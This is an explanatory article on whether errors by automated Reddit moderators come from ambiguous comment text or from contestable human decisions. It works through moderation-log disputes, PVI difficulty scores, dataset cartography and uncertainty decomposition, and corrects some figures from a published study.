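# Whether ambiguous text or contestable human decisions explain the errors of automated moderation

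## What counts as an error when an automated moderator disagrees with a person?

Content moderation means deciding which posts and comments may stay up on an online platform. People and software share this work, and the software ranges from lists of forbidden words to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers mostly test the software by running it on items that people have already judged and counting how often the two decisions match. The human decision, such as "approve" or "remove", or "toxic" or "not toxic", is the recorded label. If the software's decision differs from the recorded label, the mismatch is a moderation error and counts against the software.

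When an automated moderator disagrees with a person, the program is not always at fault. The comment's text may not have contained enough information to decide the case, and the moderator may have relied on information the program didn't have. Or the moderator may have made a decision that an equally competent colleague would have made the other way. People easily confuse these two explanations because both produce the same mismatch in a table of results. Much of the evidence about them comes from Reddit, and it is easier to understand once one knows how comments there are labeled.

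### How a comment on Reddit gets approved or removed

Reddit is a discussion site of more than 100,000 communities, or subreddits, with over 130 million daily visitors, according to The Next Web's *Reddit's new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026). Under Reddit's content policy, the company's staff enforce site-wide rules, and each community's volunteer moderators enforce the rules of that community. The volunteers mostly write those rules too, with what *Reddit Rules and Rulers* (2025) describes as enormous leeway and minimal guidance. A comment can therefore be fine in one subreddit and removable in another because their rules differ. Moderators disagree with each other only when two from the same community make different decisions about the same comment.

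Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, surveyed 110 moderators about this work and describe how an item moves through moderation. Moderators find some bad comments through ordinary reading, but in a large community they cannot read everything. They also rely on user reports, Reddit's spam detection and AutoModerator, a bot that each community's moderators configure with words and patterns to look for. Depending on the settings, AutoModerator flags a matching comment or removes it before anyone has looked. All of these items go to the moderation queue, where a moderator can approve an item, remove it, mark it as spam or lock the thread.

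Human moderators often look at more than the item. Respondents to the survey described opening the thread to judge tone, checking how the team had handled similar cases, and asking colleagues for a second opinion on Discord, a chat service. One moderator of a subreddit about books looks outside Reddit to check whether a cover belongs to a real book. Moderators also differ in what they consult. One respondent reads a user's history across the whole site to decide whether a borderline remark was a joke or part of a habit of trolling, while another refuses to hold anything outside the community against a user.

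Two moderators can also act on the same item without noticing each other, which Bajpai and Chandrasekharan call a collision. This usually only wastes time, but occasionally one moderator removes a post while the other tries to approve it, and the team resolves the conflict afterwards in a chat.

Reddit records every removal, approval and ban in the community's moderation log. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which AutoModerator removes a comment for containing a word on its list, a moderator restores it, and a second moderator removes it again. The comment stays down because the last action, rather than a vote, determines the outcome. A later action that undoes an earlier one is a reversal. An item on which at least two moderators, including bots, took opposite actions is a disputed case, the "gray area" of the paper's title.

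### From the log to the recorded label

Logs like this appeal to researchers because they contain many real decisions that nobody had to pay annotators to make. Alipour and colleagues used logs from communities that had opted into publishing them. They kept only approvals and removals, excluding other actions such as changes to settings. They also discarded all actions after the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, in case language models had begun to change how moderators behaved. They treated the last action on each item as the "ground truth", reasoning that this decision persisted on the platform. To test a language model, they gave it the comment and the community's name, description and rules, and asked it to approve or remove the comment.

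Treating the last action as the correct answer is a reasonable convention, since researchers have to pick one and the last action determined what users of the site saw. But it only shows what happened to the comment, not whether a different moderator would have done the same. In the example above, a program that answers "approve" agrees with the first moderator and disagrees with the second, so it is counted as wrong. If the second moderator had not reviewed the comment, the same answer would have been counted as correct.

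The labels also mean slightly less than their names suggest. Samory (2021), in *On Positive Moderation Decisions*, separates content that moderators approved from content that no moderator ever reviewed. An ordinary, harmless comment usually has no label, because an approval appears in the log only when a moderator acts on a comment, typically after a user or a filter has flagged it. The "remove" label is complicated too. Alipour and colleagues point out that moderators sometimes review a whole conversation, and its comments then enter the log regardless of what each one says.

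The moderator and the language model may also disagree only because they had different information. The moderator could open the thread and the user's history, while the model in this test received just the comment and the rules.

The same kind of record is also used to train moderation tools. When Reddit introduced a harassment filter in 2024, its help page described the filter as a language model "trained on moderator actions" and on content removed by Reddit's own tools and staff, as quoted in CCStartup's *Reddit introduces AI tool to filter out harassment* (2024). If some of the labels in such a record could have gone the other way, the model learns from those too, and the record doesn't show which ones they are.

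### Unclear text and contestable labels

Text difficulty is how hard it is to predict the recorded label from the words of the item alone. A label is contestable if another competent person, seeing the same material, could reasonably have chosen the opposite label. Both people must see the same material; otherwise, their decisions may differ only because one had less information. For example, one moderator might remove a comment after reading the thread, while another approves it without reading the thread.

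Crossing the two ideas gives four kinds of case. The comments in the table are invented.

| | Settled label | Contestable label |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear text** | "Get 5,000 followers for $10, link in my profile." The community is about cooking and bans advertising. Any moderator would remove it. | "That is a moronic argument and you should be embarrassed." Everybody reads this as an insult. Some moderators remove it under a rule to be civil, and others let rough debate stand. |
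| **Unclear text** | "Lovely blue front door, by the way." The author has followed another user from thread to thread, hinting at where she lives. Every moderator who sees that history removes the comment. | "Of course someone like you would say that." Even with the thread open, "someone like you" could refer to the user's job or to her nationality. Moderators differ on whether to give the benefit of the doubt. |

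The comment about the front door is purely a case of ambiguous text. Its label is as firm as the advertisement's, but the reason for that label isn't in the comment itself. With the insult, the only problem is that the decision is contestable. A program could understand the insult perfectly and still choose a different label from the one in the log, because moderators differ on what to allow.

Neither ambiguous text nor a contestable human decision explains an error on the advertisement. The text is enough to determine the label, and no competent person would defend the opposite one. So either the program is poor or the moderator pressed the wrong button, which would make the human label wrong but not contestable.

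The rows of the table sort comments by whether their meaning is plain, but a label that could have gone either way is hard to predict even from plain text. If difficulty means how hard the label is to predict, the insult would count as difficult along with the front door. Alipour and colleagues use PVI to score how much the text helps a model predict the recorded label, so a poor score could come from three of the four cells. Separating the explanations requires changing something and seeing whether the errors go away.

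### What to expect if one explanation or the other is right

Suppose first that unclear text causes most of the errors, and that the labels are settled. A better model given the same text should then help somewhat, because it will catch sarcasm and slang that a weaker one misses. The gains should stop once the model has extracted everything the text contains, since no model can infer a history of stalking from "lovely blue front door". Supplying the thread and the author's history should help much more. If ten more moderators saw everything the first one saw, nearly all of them should choose the label already in the log.

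If the labels are instead contestable, extra context should do little to resolve disagreement about the insult, since everyone already understands it. Context might even divide people who had agreed, because some moderators weigh a user's history and others refuse to. Ten more moderators should also split, in about the same proportion as a hundred would.

Disagreement among moderators limits how often even the best model can match the log. Let *p* be the share of competent moderators who would remove a given comment, and suppose the log holds the decision of one of them, picked more or less at random. A program does best by always giving the more popular answer, so its expected rate of agreement with the log is at most the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*. If 70 moderators in 100 would remove the comment, the ideal program would choose removal and still mismatch the log 30% of the time. It could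 do better only by identifying which moderator was on duty, which would improve its predictions of that person's decisions but not its judgment of the comment.

A fairly clean test is to score the same program twice, first against the single decision in the log and then against the majority decision of a large panel that saw the same material. The score will hardly change if the labels are settled, because the panel will reach the same decisions as the log, but it can change a lot if they are contestable. In the example where 70 in 100 people agree, a program that always sides with the majority goes from 70% agreement to nearly 100%.

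The test fails if the panel sees only the text. Ten people who read "lovely blue front door" without context will probably disagree, and their disagreement will look just like a difference of judgement. Many sets of comments were annotated by people who saw only an isolated sentence, so a split among annotators may not mean that the label was contestable. Real items will often have both problems, and for those it makes sense to ask how much of the error each change removes.

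### Macro-F1 and kappa

Most results in this field are reported as one of two numbers. One is plain accuracy, the share of the program's decisions that match the moderators' decisions. It is misleading when one label is much more common than the other. If moderators approved 90 of 100 comments and removed 10, a program that approves everything would be 90% accurate but would catch none of the comments the moderators removed.

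Macro-F1 corrects for this by giving each label equal weight. For the label "remove", precision is the share of the program's removals that the moderators also removed, and recall is the share of the moderators' removals that the program also removed. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "remove" and "approve". The program that approves everything gets about 0.95 for "approve" and 0 for "remove", so its macro-F1 is about 0.47. A perfect score is 1. On a sample with equal numbers of both labels, tossing a coin gives about 0.5, which is the baseline for scores on balanced data.

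Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. If *a* is the observed share of matching decisions and *c* is the share expected if both raters decided at random but kept their overall removal rates, then kappa is (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*). It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance, which is all that the program that approves everything achieves. Suppose two moderators each remove 10 comments in 100 and agree on 90. Chance alone would give agreement of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44, which is much weaker than "90% agreement" suggests.

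Neither kappa nor macro-F1 shows whether the program or the moderator is wrong when they disagree. Kappa treats the two alike by design. Macro-F1 also stays the same if the program's decisions are treated as correct instead of the moderators', because the swap only exchanges precision and recall. It helps to compare the program's agreement with moderators to the moderators' agreement with each other. If two moderators reach a kappa of 0.44 with each other, a program that reaches 0.44 with either of them matches that moderator about as well as a colleague does.

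### Why the cause matters

Each cause needs a different fix, and the wrong one can be expensive. If the text is unclear, the fix is to give the program the thread and the user's history, or to leave such comments to people who can look up that context. Buying a larger model usually won't help much if it sees the same isolated comments. If the label is contestable, more context won't help, and the community has to decide whether it wants a second moderator on close calls, a body of precedents, or a clearer rule where the wording supports both answers. It can also train its moderators. Reddit added onboarding tools for new moderators in early 2026 (PiunikaWeb, 2026), and one moderator in Bajpai and Chandrasekharan's survey already uses conflicting decisions by trial moderators to teach them.

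Crude filters need a third kind of repair, which Reddit is attempting. *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (Horne, 2026) describes the site's Rules Hub, which uses language models to judge whether a comment violates the intent of a rule, where AutoModerator usually looks for words and patterns. Reddit tested it with moderators from more than 700 communities and opened it to newly created ones in August 2026, but said it was not ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities. A tool like this could plausibly fix errors that come from matching words without regard to meaning. It is less useful for the insult in the table, because the moderators themselves disagree about what the rule intends. Moderators can choose which rules the system enforces and whether a match goes to the queue, gets filtered or is removed at once, according to an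 announcement quoted by Social Media Today. A community that knew which of its rules produced contestable decisions could let the program remove advertisements outright and send the insults to a person.

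## What does a difficulty score computed from text measure?

A community with many comments might want a program to separate those that lacked context from those that could have been decided either way. Several scores look suited to this. Researchers compute them by training a model to predict the recorded labels from the comments' text, then checking how well it did on each comment. Alipour and colleagues used one such score, PVI, to compare disputed and undisputed cases on Reddit.

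PVI (pointwise V-information) measures how much a comment's text raises or lowers the probability that a particular model gives to the recorded label. Ambiguous text, a contestable decision, a mistaken label or a weak model can each produce a low score, and the score alone doesn't show which one did. This limit follows from the formula, so a larger sample wouldn't remove it.

### Information that a model can use

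The idea behind PVI comes from *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), which defines information relative to the set of models that the observer may use, called the predictive family V. Classical information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s, measures how much one thing reveals about another to an observer who can do unlimited computation. The paper gives the example of an intercepted message in code. By the classical measure, it reveals as much about an opponent's plans as the same message in plain language, because enough computing would break the code. In practice, a reader without the key learns nothing from it.

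Their definition compares two guessing games. In the first, a model from V predicts the label without the text, and in the second it has the text. The penalty for each guess is −log2 of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. Certainty in the correct label costs nothing, a probability of one half costs 1 bit, and a probability of one quarter costs 2 bits. V-information is the drop in the average penalty when the text becomes available:

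I(X → Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Here X is the text, Y is the label, and each H is the lowest average penalty that any model in V can reach. If the text is unrelated to the label, the result is zero. It can't fall below zero, because Xu and colleagues require every family to include models that ignore the text. Decrypting a message adds a great deal of V-information, even though it adds no information in Shannon's sense, because an ordinary language model can use the decrypted words to predict the label.

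Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, used this quantity to measure how hard a dataset is for a given model. One of their examples was a collection of posts that people had labeled as hate speech, offensive or neither. The text held 0.724 bits of information that BERT, an early language model, could use. When they deleted everything except 50 potentially offensive words, 0.490 bits remained, about two thirds of the original amount. A post can evidently be "easy" because it contains a word that usually goes with one label, which is roughly how a keyword filter works. Some of the words were terms from African-American English that predicted the label "offensive" even where the writer meant no offense, so on some easy posts the model may be reproducing the annotators' bias.

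### The score for a single comment

Ethayarajh and colleagues also introduced PVI, which applies the same comparison to one item:

PVI = log2 p(y | x) − log2 p(y)

In this formula, y is the recorded label and x is the text. The first probability comes from a model given the text, and the second from a baseline without it. A PVI of 1 means the text doubled the probability of the recorded label, and a PVI of −1 means it halved it. The average over all items is the V-information of the dataset. Individual scores can be negative, even though the true average can't.

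Alipour and colleagues computed PVI for a sample of 24,000 cases, 1,000 from each of 24 communities, with equal numbers of approvals and removals. They split the sample into five parts and fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, on four of them, which means that they trained an existing model further to predict these labels. Then they noted the probability that it gave to the recorded label of each comment in the fifth part. They repeated this until every part had been left out once, so each score comes from a model that never trained on that comment. Without this precaution, a large network could memorize the labels, including wrong ones, and almost every comment would look easy.

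For the original baseline, Ethayarajh and colleagues fine-tuned a second model on the same labels with an empty string in place of every text. Such a model can learn only how common each label is. Alipour and colleagues instead used the frequency of each label in the training parts, which should give nearly identical results. In a balanced sample, both labels have a base rate of 0.5, whose base-2 logarithm is −1, so the formula simplifies to PVI = 1 + log2 p(y | x).

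Suppose the model gives "remove" a probability of 0.95. If the logged decision is "remove", PVI is 1 + log2 0.95, or +0.93. If the logged decision is "approve", the model gave it a probability of only 0.05, and PVI is −3.32. PVI cannot exceed +1 but has no lower limit, so a few confident predictions that contradict the log can greatly lower an average. Alipour and colleagues sensibly compared whole distributions of scores instead of averages.

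Balancing the sample simplifies the arithmetic, but the scores then describe the sample, not a working moderation queue. If moderators approve 90% of the items in a queue, an approved comment can't score above log2(1 / 0.9), or about 0.15, however clear it is. A score near zero in that queue may only mean that the label was easy to guess without reading the comment.

### Two causes, one score

If a model had learned everything it could from the text, moderators would have removed 70% of the comments to which it gave a 0.7 probability of removal. Even this model would produce the same scores for ambiguous text and for contestable decisions.

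Suppose there are two batches of comments. In the first, half the comments come from users who are stalking somebody and half are innocent, but the two halves are worded the same. Every moderator who looks up the history removes the stalkers' comments, and every moderator approves the innocent ones. In the second batch, each comment is a plain insult that half of all moderators would remove and half would approve. Both batches end up in the log with as many removals as approvals, and nothing in the text predicts which comment got which label. The best probability estimate from the text is 0.5 for either label, so PVI is 1 + log2 0.5 = 0 for every comment in both batches.

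The same holds for other probabilities. Let *q* be the share of competent moderators who would remove a given comment after seeing everything relevant. The model has no access to *q*, so at best it can give the average of *q* over all comments it cannot distinguish. If that average is 0.7, the moderators may all agree to remove 70% of those comments and keep the rest, or 70% of the moderators may favor removing each comment. PVI is the same in both cases because it depends only on the average and the recorded label.

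In *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) find the same confusion across research on language models. Some researchers treat a model's probability as an estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct, while others treat it as the share of people who would choose each answer. An even split between two answers could therefore mean either that both are acceptable or that the prediction is unreliable.

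The invented comments used earlier to illustrate clear and unclear text, and settled and contestable labels, can also show how the scores might look. The probabilities here are invented too, but a model that sees only the text could plausibly produce them.

| Comment | Probability of "remove" | PVI if removed | PVI if approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement for followers (clear, settled) | 0.95 | +0.93 | −3.32 |
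| "That is a moronic argument…" (clear, contestable) | 0.70 | +0.49 | −0.74 |
| "Lovely blue front door, by the way." (unclear, settled) | 0.05 | −3.32 | +0.93 |
| "Of course someone like you would say that." (unclear, contestable) | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The comment about the front door scores −3.32 because every moderator who knows the history removes it. An advertisement that a moderator approved by accident gets the same score. The insult, on which moderators disagree, scores much closer to the middle. The comments with the lowest PVI are therefore a case of missing context and an accidental approval, rather than the contestable decision.

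### What the lowest-scoring comments look like

*Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly* (2023) gives the usual interpretation of a low PVI, that the input contains little information. This fits a score near zero but not a score of −3, because a text with no information would leave the model at the base rate. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) has a better description of negative scores, that the model would have done better to ignore the input. For a score to be strongly negative, something in the text must have led the model to strongly favor one label when the log contains the other.

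Alipour and colleagues print a few comments with their scores. With balanced labels, the probability the model gave to the final action is 2 to the power of (PVI − 1). The lowest score, −2.887, belongs to a comment whose writer had doubted something but concluded that "it was a good experiment". The comment was removed, and the model had given removal a probability of about 7%. Another removed comment begins "Glad to see we're on our way back up!" and mentions buying during a quiet spell at work. It scored −2.412, which corresponds to a probability of about 9%.

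Neither comment is hard to read, but it is surprising that both were removed. Perhaps a moderator took down the whole thread, the author had broken rules before, or somebody made a mistake. Both come from cases in which only human moderators disagreed, so at least one moderator had approved each comment. The model's answer matched that moderator's decision, yet the comments still received two of the worst scores in the list.

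Some decisions to leave content up are surprising too. A post about Seth Rich, a murdered Democratic Party employee, demanded that a woman be "tried and hanged", but it stayed up and scored −2.744. A high score doesn't guarantee that moderators agreed. An abusive comment whose author asked to be banned scored +0.906, which means the model gave its removal a probability of about 94%, but at least one moderator had approved that comment too.

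These are a few examples the researchers picked, so they can't show how common each type is. Some very low scores would occur even if nothing had gone wrong. Suppose moderators remove 7 in 100 of the comments that the model rates as probably harmless, and the model's probability is exactly right. Then, of every 100 such comments, 93 score about +0.9 and 7 score about −2.8. The average is still positive, at +0.63. A list of the lowest scores will consist mostly of exceptions like these 7, and the score doesn't explain why they were exceptions.

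The lists that Ethayarajh and colleagues print for two other datasets contain a similar mixture. In one dataset, annotators had to decide whether the first sentence of a pair implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. One pair, in which a picture of a laughing woman supposedly implies "The woman is not laughing", is plainly mislabeled and scored −7.9 with BERT. A pair in which women enjoying table tennis implies women playing ping pong scored even lower, at −8.7, although its label is right. Presumably BERT failed to connect the two names of the game. In the other dataset, on grammar, "Cynthia chewed." has the label "ungrammatical" and a score of −3.5. The researchers think the sentence might be acceptable, since one can chew without chewing anything in particular. All three items are among the ten hardest in their datasets.

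### Difficult for which model?

Alipour and colleagues go further, writing that their measures "prove the intrinsic difficulty" of cases that divide human moderators, and infer that more capable models may not be enough. PVI can't support a claim this strong, because V-information depends on the observer. For example, an encrypted message is very difficult only for a reader without the key.

In this case the observer was one RoBERTa-large model, fine-tuned on about 19,000 cases and given only the comment's text. It didn't have the thread, the community's rules or the community's name. Because rules differ between communities, a model that isn't given the community may have to assign a middling probability to a comment, although each community's moderators may have no doubt about it. A low score may therefore come from a case that could be decided with one more line of input.

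PVI scores agree more closely between models on some datasets than on others. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared four models. On the sentence pairs, the correlations between the models' scores were above 0.80, and retraining BERT from different random starting points gave correlations of about 0.88. On the grammar dataset, the correlations between models were only 0.40 to 0.65. The researchers attribute this to the grammar sentences containing less usable information, which makes individual scores noisier. They would expect a correlation close to zero on a dataset with no usable information.

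Reddit comments probably resemble the grammar sentences more than the easier pairs. Alipour and colleagues tested six language models on the same sample, and none got above a macro-F1 of 0.61 for any type of case, even with the community's rules in the prompt. This suggests that any single comment's difficulty score could change considerably with a different model.

The scores do reflect more than the quirks of RoBERTa, since they also helped to predict whether the much larger Llama 70B would match a moderator's decision. They are also related to human difficulty. For the sentence pairs, average PVI was higher where more annotators had agreed with the recorded label. So PVI is a reasonable way to find groups of items that models struggle to predict from text. But agreement between models doesn't establish that a case is undecidable, because all models that see only the text are missing the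 same surrounding thread.

### Watching a model learn

Difficulty can also be scored from a model's predictions throughout training. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, trained a model over several passes through the data and recorded, after each pass, the probability it gave to each item's recorded label. The average of these probabilities is the item's "confidence", and their standard deviation is its "variability". Plotting one against the other maps the dataset. Items with high confidence and low variability are "easy to learn", and items that are low on both are "hard to learn". Items with high variability are called "ambiguous", which is unfortunate here because it means only that the model's predictions kept changing.

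To test whether the map would reveal labeling mistakes, the researchers flipped 1% of the labels in a dataset of fill-in-the-blank questions and trained again. The flipped items moved towards low confidence. They then built a simple detector from the confidence score, ran it on the original labels, and re-annotated 50 of the items it flagged and 50 that it didn't. Of the flagged items, 67% were mislabeled or too ambiguous to decide, against 13% of the others. For the sentence pairs, the figures were 76% and 4%. This is good evidence that the map finds problematic items, but the figures don't separate mislabeled items from ambiguous ones.

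Human annotators disagreed more on low-confidence examples, but once confidence was known, the second axis, variability, added little information about whether they agreed. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that confidence and PVI track each other closely, so the two are nearly the same measure.

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, tested whether such maps can separate mistakes from legitimate differences. They had four annotators label 500 sentence pairs and counted a label as a mistake if the people who had chosen it rejected their own reasons for it when they reviewed them later. They then ranked all the labels by how likely they seemed to be mistakes. Measured by average precision, where a perfect ranking gets 100, random order got 14.7, the map's confidence score got 22.8, and a count of how many of the four annotators had chosen each label got 40.8. The model's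 confidence score was a poor substitute for several human labels, but it was quite useful alongside them. Using it only to break ties in the count raised the result to 50.4, higher than the 46.5 obtained from annotators' verdicts on each other's reasons.

### Reducible and irreducible uncertainty

Statisticians distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. The standard survey, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019), describes aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible, like the outcome of a fair coin toss, and epistemic uncertainty as the part that more knowledge could in principle remove. Contestable labels might seem to be aleatoric and everything else epistemic.

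Missing context doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. A model that receives only the comment can't predict the stalker's history, and training it on a million more comments without their histories wouldn't change that. Adding the history removes the uncertainty. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) makes the general point that noise one model can't reduce may become explainable variation in a model that tracks more variables. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proposes a separate category for uncertainty that researchers can remove only by changing where the data comes from. The comment about the front door fits that category well, while a model that has never seen the phrase "ping pong" just needs more examples.

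A popular way to tell the two kinds apart is to train many networks on the same data and compare their predictions. As *JUCAL* (2026) explains, the uncertainty counts as aleatoric if all the networks give probabilities near 0.5, and as epistemic if their predictions conflict. This could identify comments that the models have not learned to handle. But well-trained networks that see only the text would all give 0.5 for both the stalkers' comments and the insults.

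### Data that would separate the causes

The most direct remedy is to collect a second label for each item. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, use the example of a model that gives a 50% chance that a patient's bone needs a cast. The X-rays that get this prediction may all be ambiguous, or half may clearly call for a cast and half clearly not, and the model can't separate them. With one doctor's opinion per X-ray, the data look the same in both cases. With two independent opinions per X-ray, doctors give all four combinations of yes and no equally often if the X-rays are ambiguous, but only yes-yes or no-no if they are clear.

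The same reasoning works for moderators. If a share *q* of them would remove a comment, two moderators chosen at random disagree about it with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). In the batch of stalkers and innocent users, *q* is always 0 or 1, so two moderators who both check the history never disagree. In the batch of insults, *q* is always one half, so they disagree on half of the comments. A disagreement rate of 25% could mean that a batch contains equal numbers of both kinds of comment. Two labels on each of many comments are enough to describe a batch as a whole, but deciding whether one particular comment is contestable takes more labels.

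Better training methods can't extract this information from single labels. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) shows that a model trained on one answer per input can estimate only the total uncertainty, unless one makes further assumptions about the data. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) instead uses pairs of answers, training a model to predict one person's answer while it has access to another's. If the first answer improves the prediction of the second, the model was missing something that the people knew. If it doesn't, the answers really do vary. Baan and colleagues note that most language datasets record only one annotation per item. Moderation logs do contain second actions on some comments, but these are not independent opinions, because the first moderator has already changed the comment's status.

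Added context is the other useful kind of data, and V-information works well for measuring its effect. Ethayarajh and colleagues describe a conditional version, which measures how many bits an input adds to what the model already has. In the hate speech data, the 50 offensive words added 0.482 bits to what BERT could get from a post's general sentiment. For moderation, one could fine-tune one model on comments alone and another on comments with the thread and the author's history, then compare their average penalties. The penalty should fall from 1 bit to nearly zero for the stalkers and innocent users but stay at 1 bit for the insults.

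A clear drop would show that context had been missing. No drop would be weaker evidence, since the model may be unable to use a long thread that a moderator would understand at once. It therefore makes sense to also collect second labels from moderators who can see the thread. Asking the same moderator again after a few weeks would also help identify slips, which neither more context nor a better model can predict.

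## What does it show when a moderator's decision is reversed?

In most reversals in the Reddit moderation logs, a person approved a comment that a bot had removed, so these reversals are not evidence that two people disagreed about the same comment. On large platforms, a second review usually follows a complaint, and the people who complain are not a random sample of users.

### Five years of Reddit logs

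Alipour and colleagues collected five years of public logs, ending in November 2022, from 24 subreddits. They chose the communities with the most data, each with at least 250 disputed cases that ended in approval and 250 that ended in removal. The communities that publish their logs are mostly political or controversial, such as r/conspiracy and r/socialism, so their moderators may well disagree more than moderators of communities on less contentious topics.

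The logs hold 4,272,178 approvals and removals, covering about 3.7 million comments. The researchers counted an account as a bot if its name contained a string such as "auto" or "bot", which gave them 67 bots and 783 human moderators. The human moderators took 55.9% of the actions and bots took the rest.

They then sorted the cases into four groups by whether moderators had taken opposite actions and whether a bot was involved. Disputed cases are "gray-human" if all the moderators were people and "gray-bot" if at least one was a bot. Undisputed cases are split the same way into "undisputed-human" and "undisputed-bot". A dispute requires two different moderators, so a case is undisputed if one person removes a comment by accident and restores it a minute later. A bot's removal also counts as undisputed if a person confirms it or if nobody checks it.

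Disputed cases account for 578,251 actions, or 13.54% of the total. Each disputed case has at least two actions, so there can be at most about 289,000 such cases, which is 7.8% of the comments, or about one in thirteen. Alipour and colleagues describe the proportion as one case in seven, but that is the share of actions.

### People mostly reverse bots

The researchers classified disputed cases by who acted first and who acted last. The right-hand column of this table adds the share of actions people would have taken if each case had exactly two actions.

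| First and last to act | Share of disputed cases | Actions taken by people |
|---|---|---|
| Bot, then human | 87.00% | Half |
| Human, then human | 7.79% | All |
| Bot, then bot | 4.47% | None |
| Human, then bot | 0.73% | Half |

When a bot acted first in a dispute, it removed the comment 95.49% of the time, while people who acted first approved the comment 68.67% of the time. In 93.46% of the cases that went from a bot to a person, the bot removed the comment and the person approved it in the next action.

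Alipour and colleagues also write that 53.86% of the disputed total involved only human moderators, which conflicts with the table. A case with only human moderators has to begin and end with a human, and only 7.79% of cases do. Most likely, 53.86% is the share of actions in disputed cases that people took. The underlying counts, 311,465 for humans and 266,786 for bots, add up to 578,251, the number of actions. The table is also consistent with this explanation. If every case had two actions, people would have taken 0.87/2 + 0.0779 + 0.0073/2 of them, or about 52%, and some extra human actions in longer cases would make up the difference.

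If this is right, bots took part in at least 92% of disputed cases. In the abstract of the version published in May 2026, Alipour and colleagues still write that "almost half" of the cases involved automated decisions, and they offer no explanation there.

The corrected figure strengthens their claim that moderators spend much of their effort undoing bot actions. Together with the totals, it implies that a later moderator reversed about one bot action in seven, but only about one human action in a hundred. Cases that begin and end with a human make up at most 0.6% of the comments in the log. Some cases that begin with a bot and end with a human also involve a disagreement between two people, when a colleague overrules the person who corrected the bot. Even so, most disputed cases don't seem to involve people disagreeing with each other.

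Alipour and colleagues call the main pattern "overmoderation by bots". Some of it surely is overmoderation, since keyword filters catch many harmless comments. But moderators can also use AutoModerator removals to hold comments until someone has time to read them. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan note that the moderation queue is the only place on Reddit where moderators can systematically check what AutoModerator has filtered. A team that wants to read every comment from a new account before it appears could have the bot remove them all, then approve most by hand.

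At least one community went further, "spam filtering all comments by default" in response to "Anti-Evil Operations", an account run by Reddit's staff. Alipour and colleagues found a bot's notice announcing this to users among the disputed comments. Each time a moderator there approved a filtered comment, the log recorded a disputed case, although nobody had disagreed. The final label in such a case is probably sound, because a person read the comment and no colleague objected.

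### Trolling, brigading and hate speech

Bots and moderators can attach a reason to an action, but only 594,000 of the 3.7 million comments have an interpretable one. Alipour and colleagues grouped about 29,000 different wordings of the reasons into 472 clusters and assigned each cluster by hand to a type of rule. They left out comments that had entered the log only because moderators were reviewing the whole thread.

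Trolling made up almost 10% of disputed cases and 5% of undisputed ones. Hate speech (9% of disputed cases), brigading (8%), harassment (7%) and doxxing were also more common in disputed cases. Brigading is when users of one community enter another in large numbers to sway its discussions, and doxxing is publishing someone's private details. Suicide accounted for 1.5% of disputed cases and almost no undisputed ones. Format rules, such as a maximum title length, accounted for 11% of undisputed cases and seldom led to disputes.

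The researchers suggest that trolling and brigading cause disputes because moderators have to guess the writer's intent. This is plausible, and for brigading it points to unclear text more than to contestable labels, because a moderator can often settle the matter by checking where a group of users came from.

Some subjects may also be on the list because the filters for them are crude. The recorded reason often comes from the bot, in words such as "possible hate speech". If a community's filter for slurs catches many innocent comments, hate speech will be over-represented in its disputes even if the people there never disagree with each other. Bots took part in more than 90% of disputes, so this could explain much of the pattern. The comparison was between all disputed cases and all undisputed ones, so finding the subjects that divide people would require repeating it with only the disputes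 between humans.

Communities also differ in how often they correct their filters, and a bad filter leads to reversals only where someone checks its removals. In most communities, few removals under the broad heading of "content" were disputed, but in gaming communities such as r/KotakuInAction, 61% were. In political communities, only 15% of hate speech cases were disputed, and the researchers noticed that moderators there rarely restored comments caught by blunt filters for insults.

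Alipour and colleagues also grouped the disputed comments by their wording, after removing words specific to each community. The 116 resulting topics included many complaints about moderators and Reddit's management, as well as users telling each other to behave. Moderators could easily disagree about whether to leave up an attack on themselves. But the researchers grouped only disputed comments, so complaints about moderators may be just as common among undisputed ones.

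### Does the senior moderator know better?

For disputes between human moderators, the researchers compared how long each person had served. They knew when 465 of the 783 human moderators had joined their teams, which let them make this comparison for 11,587 pairs of opposite actions. On average, the moderator who reversed a decision had served 51 days longer than the one who made it (95% confidence interval 37 to 65 days). The researchers describe this as a "hierarchy of competence", in which experts correct less experienced colleagues.

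An average gap of 51 days is small, given that the join dates run from 2012 to 2025 and two moderators on the same team can have joined years apart. The interval allows a rough estimate of how much these gaps vary. If the researchers treated the pairs as independent, the standard error of the average is about 7 days, and multiplying it by the square root of 11,587 gives a standard deviation of about 770 days. If the gaps also follow a bell curve, the more senior moderator did the reversing in about 53% of pairs. A real hierarchy would probably produce a much more lopsided split.

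Even this slight imbalance may have nothing to do with competence. On Reddit, a moderator with full permissions can remove colleagues who joined the team later, but not those who joined earlier. A new moderator who disagrees with a senior colleague's decision may therefore prefer to leave it in place. Senior moderators may also routinely check newcomers' work, which would give them more opportunities to reverse decisions without making them better judges of comments.

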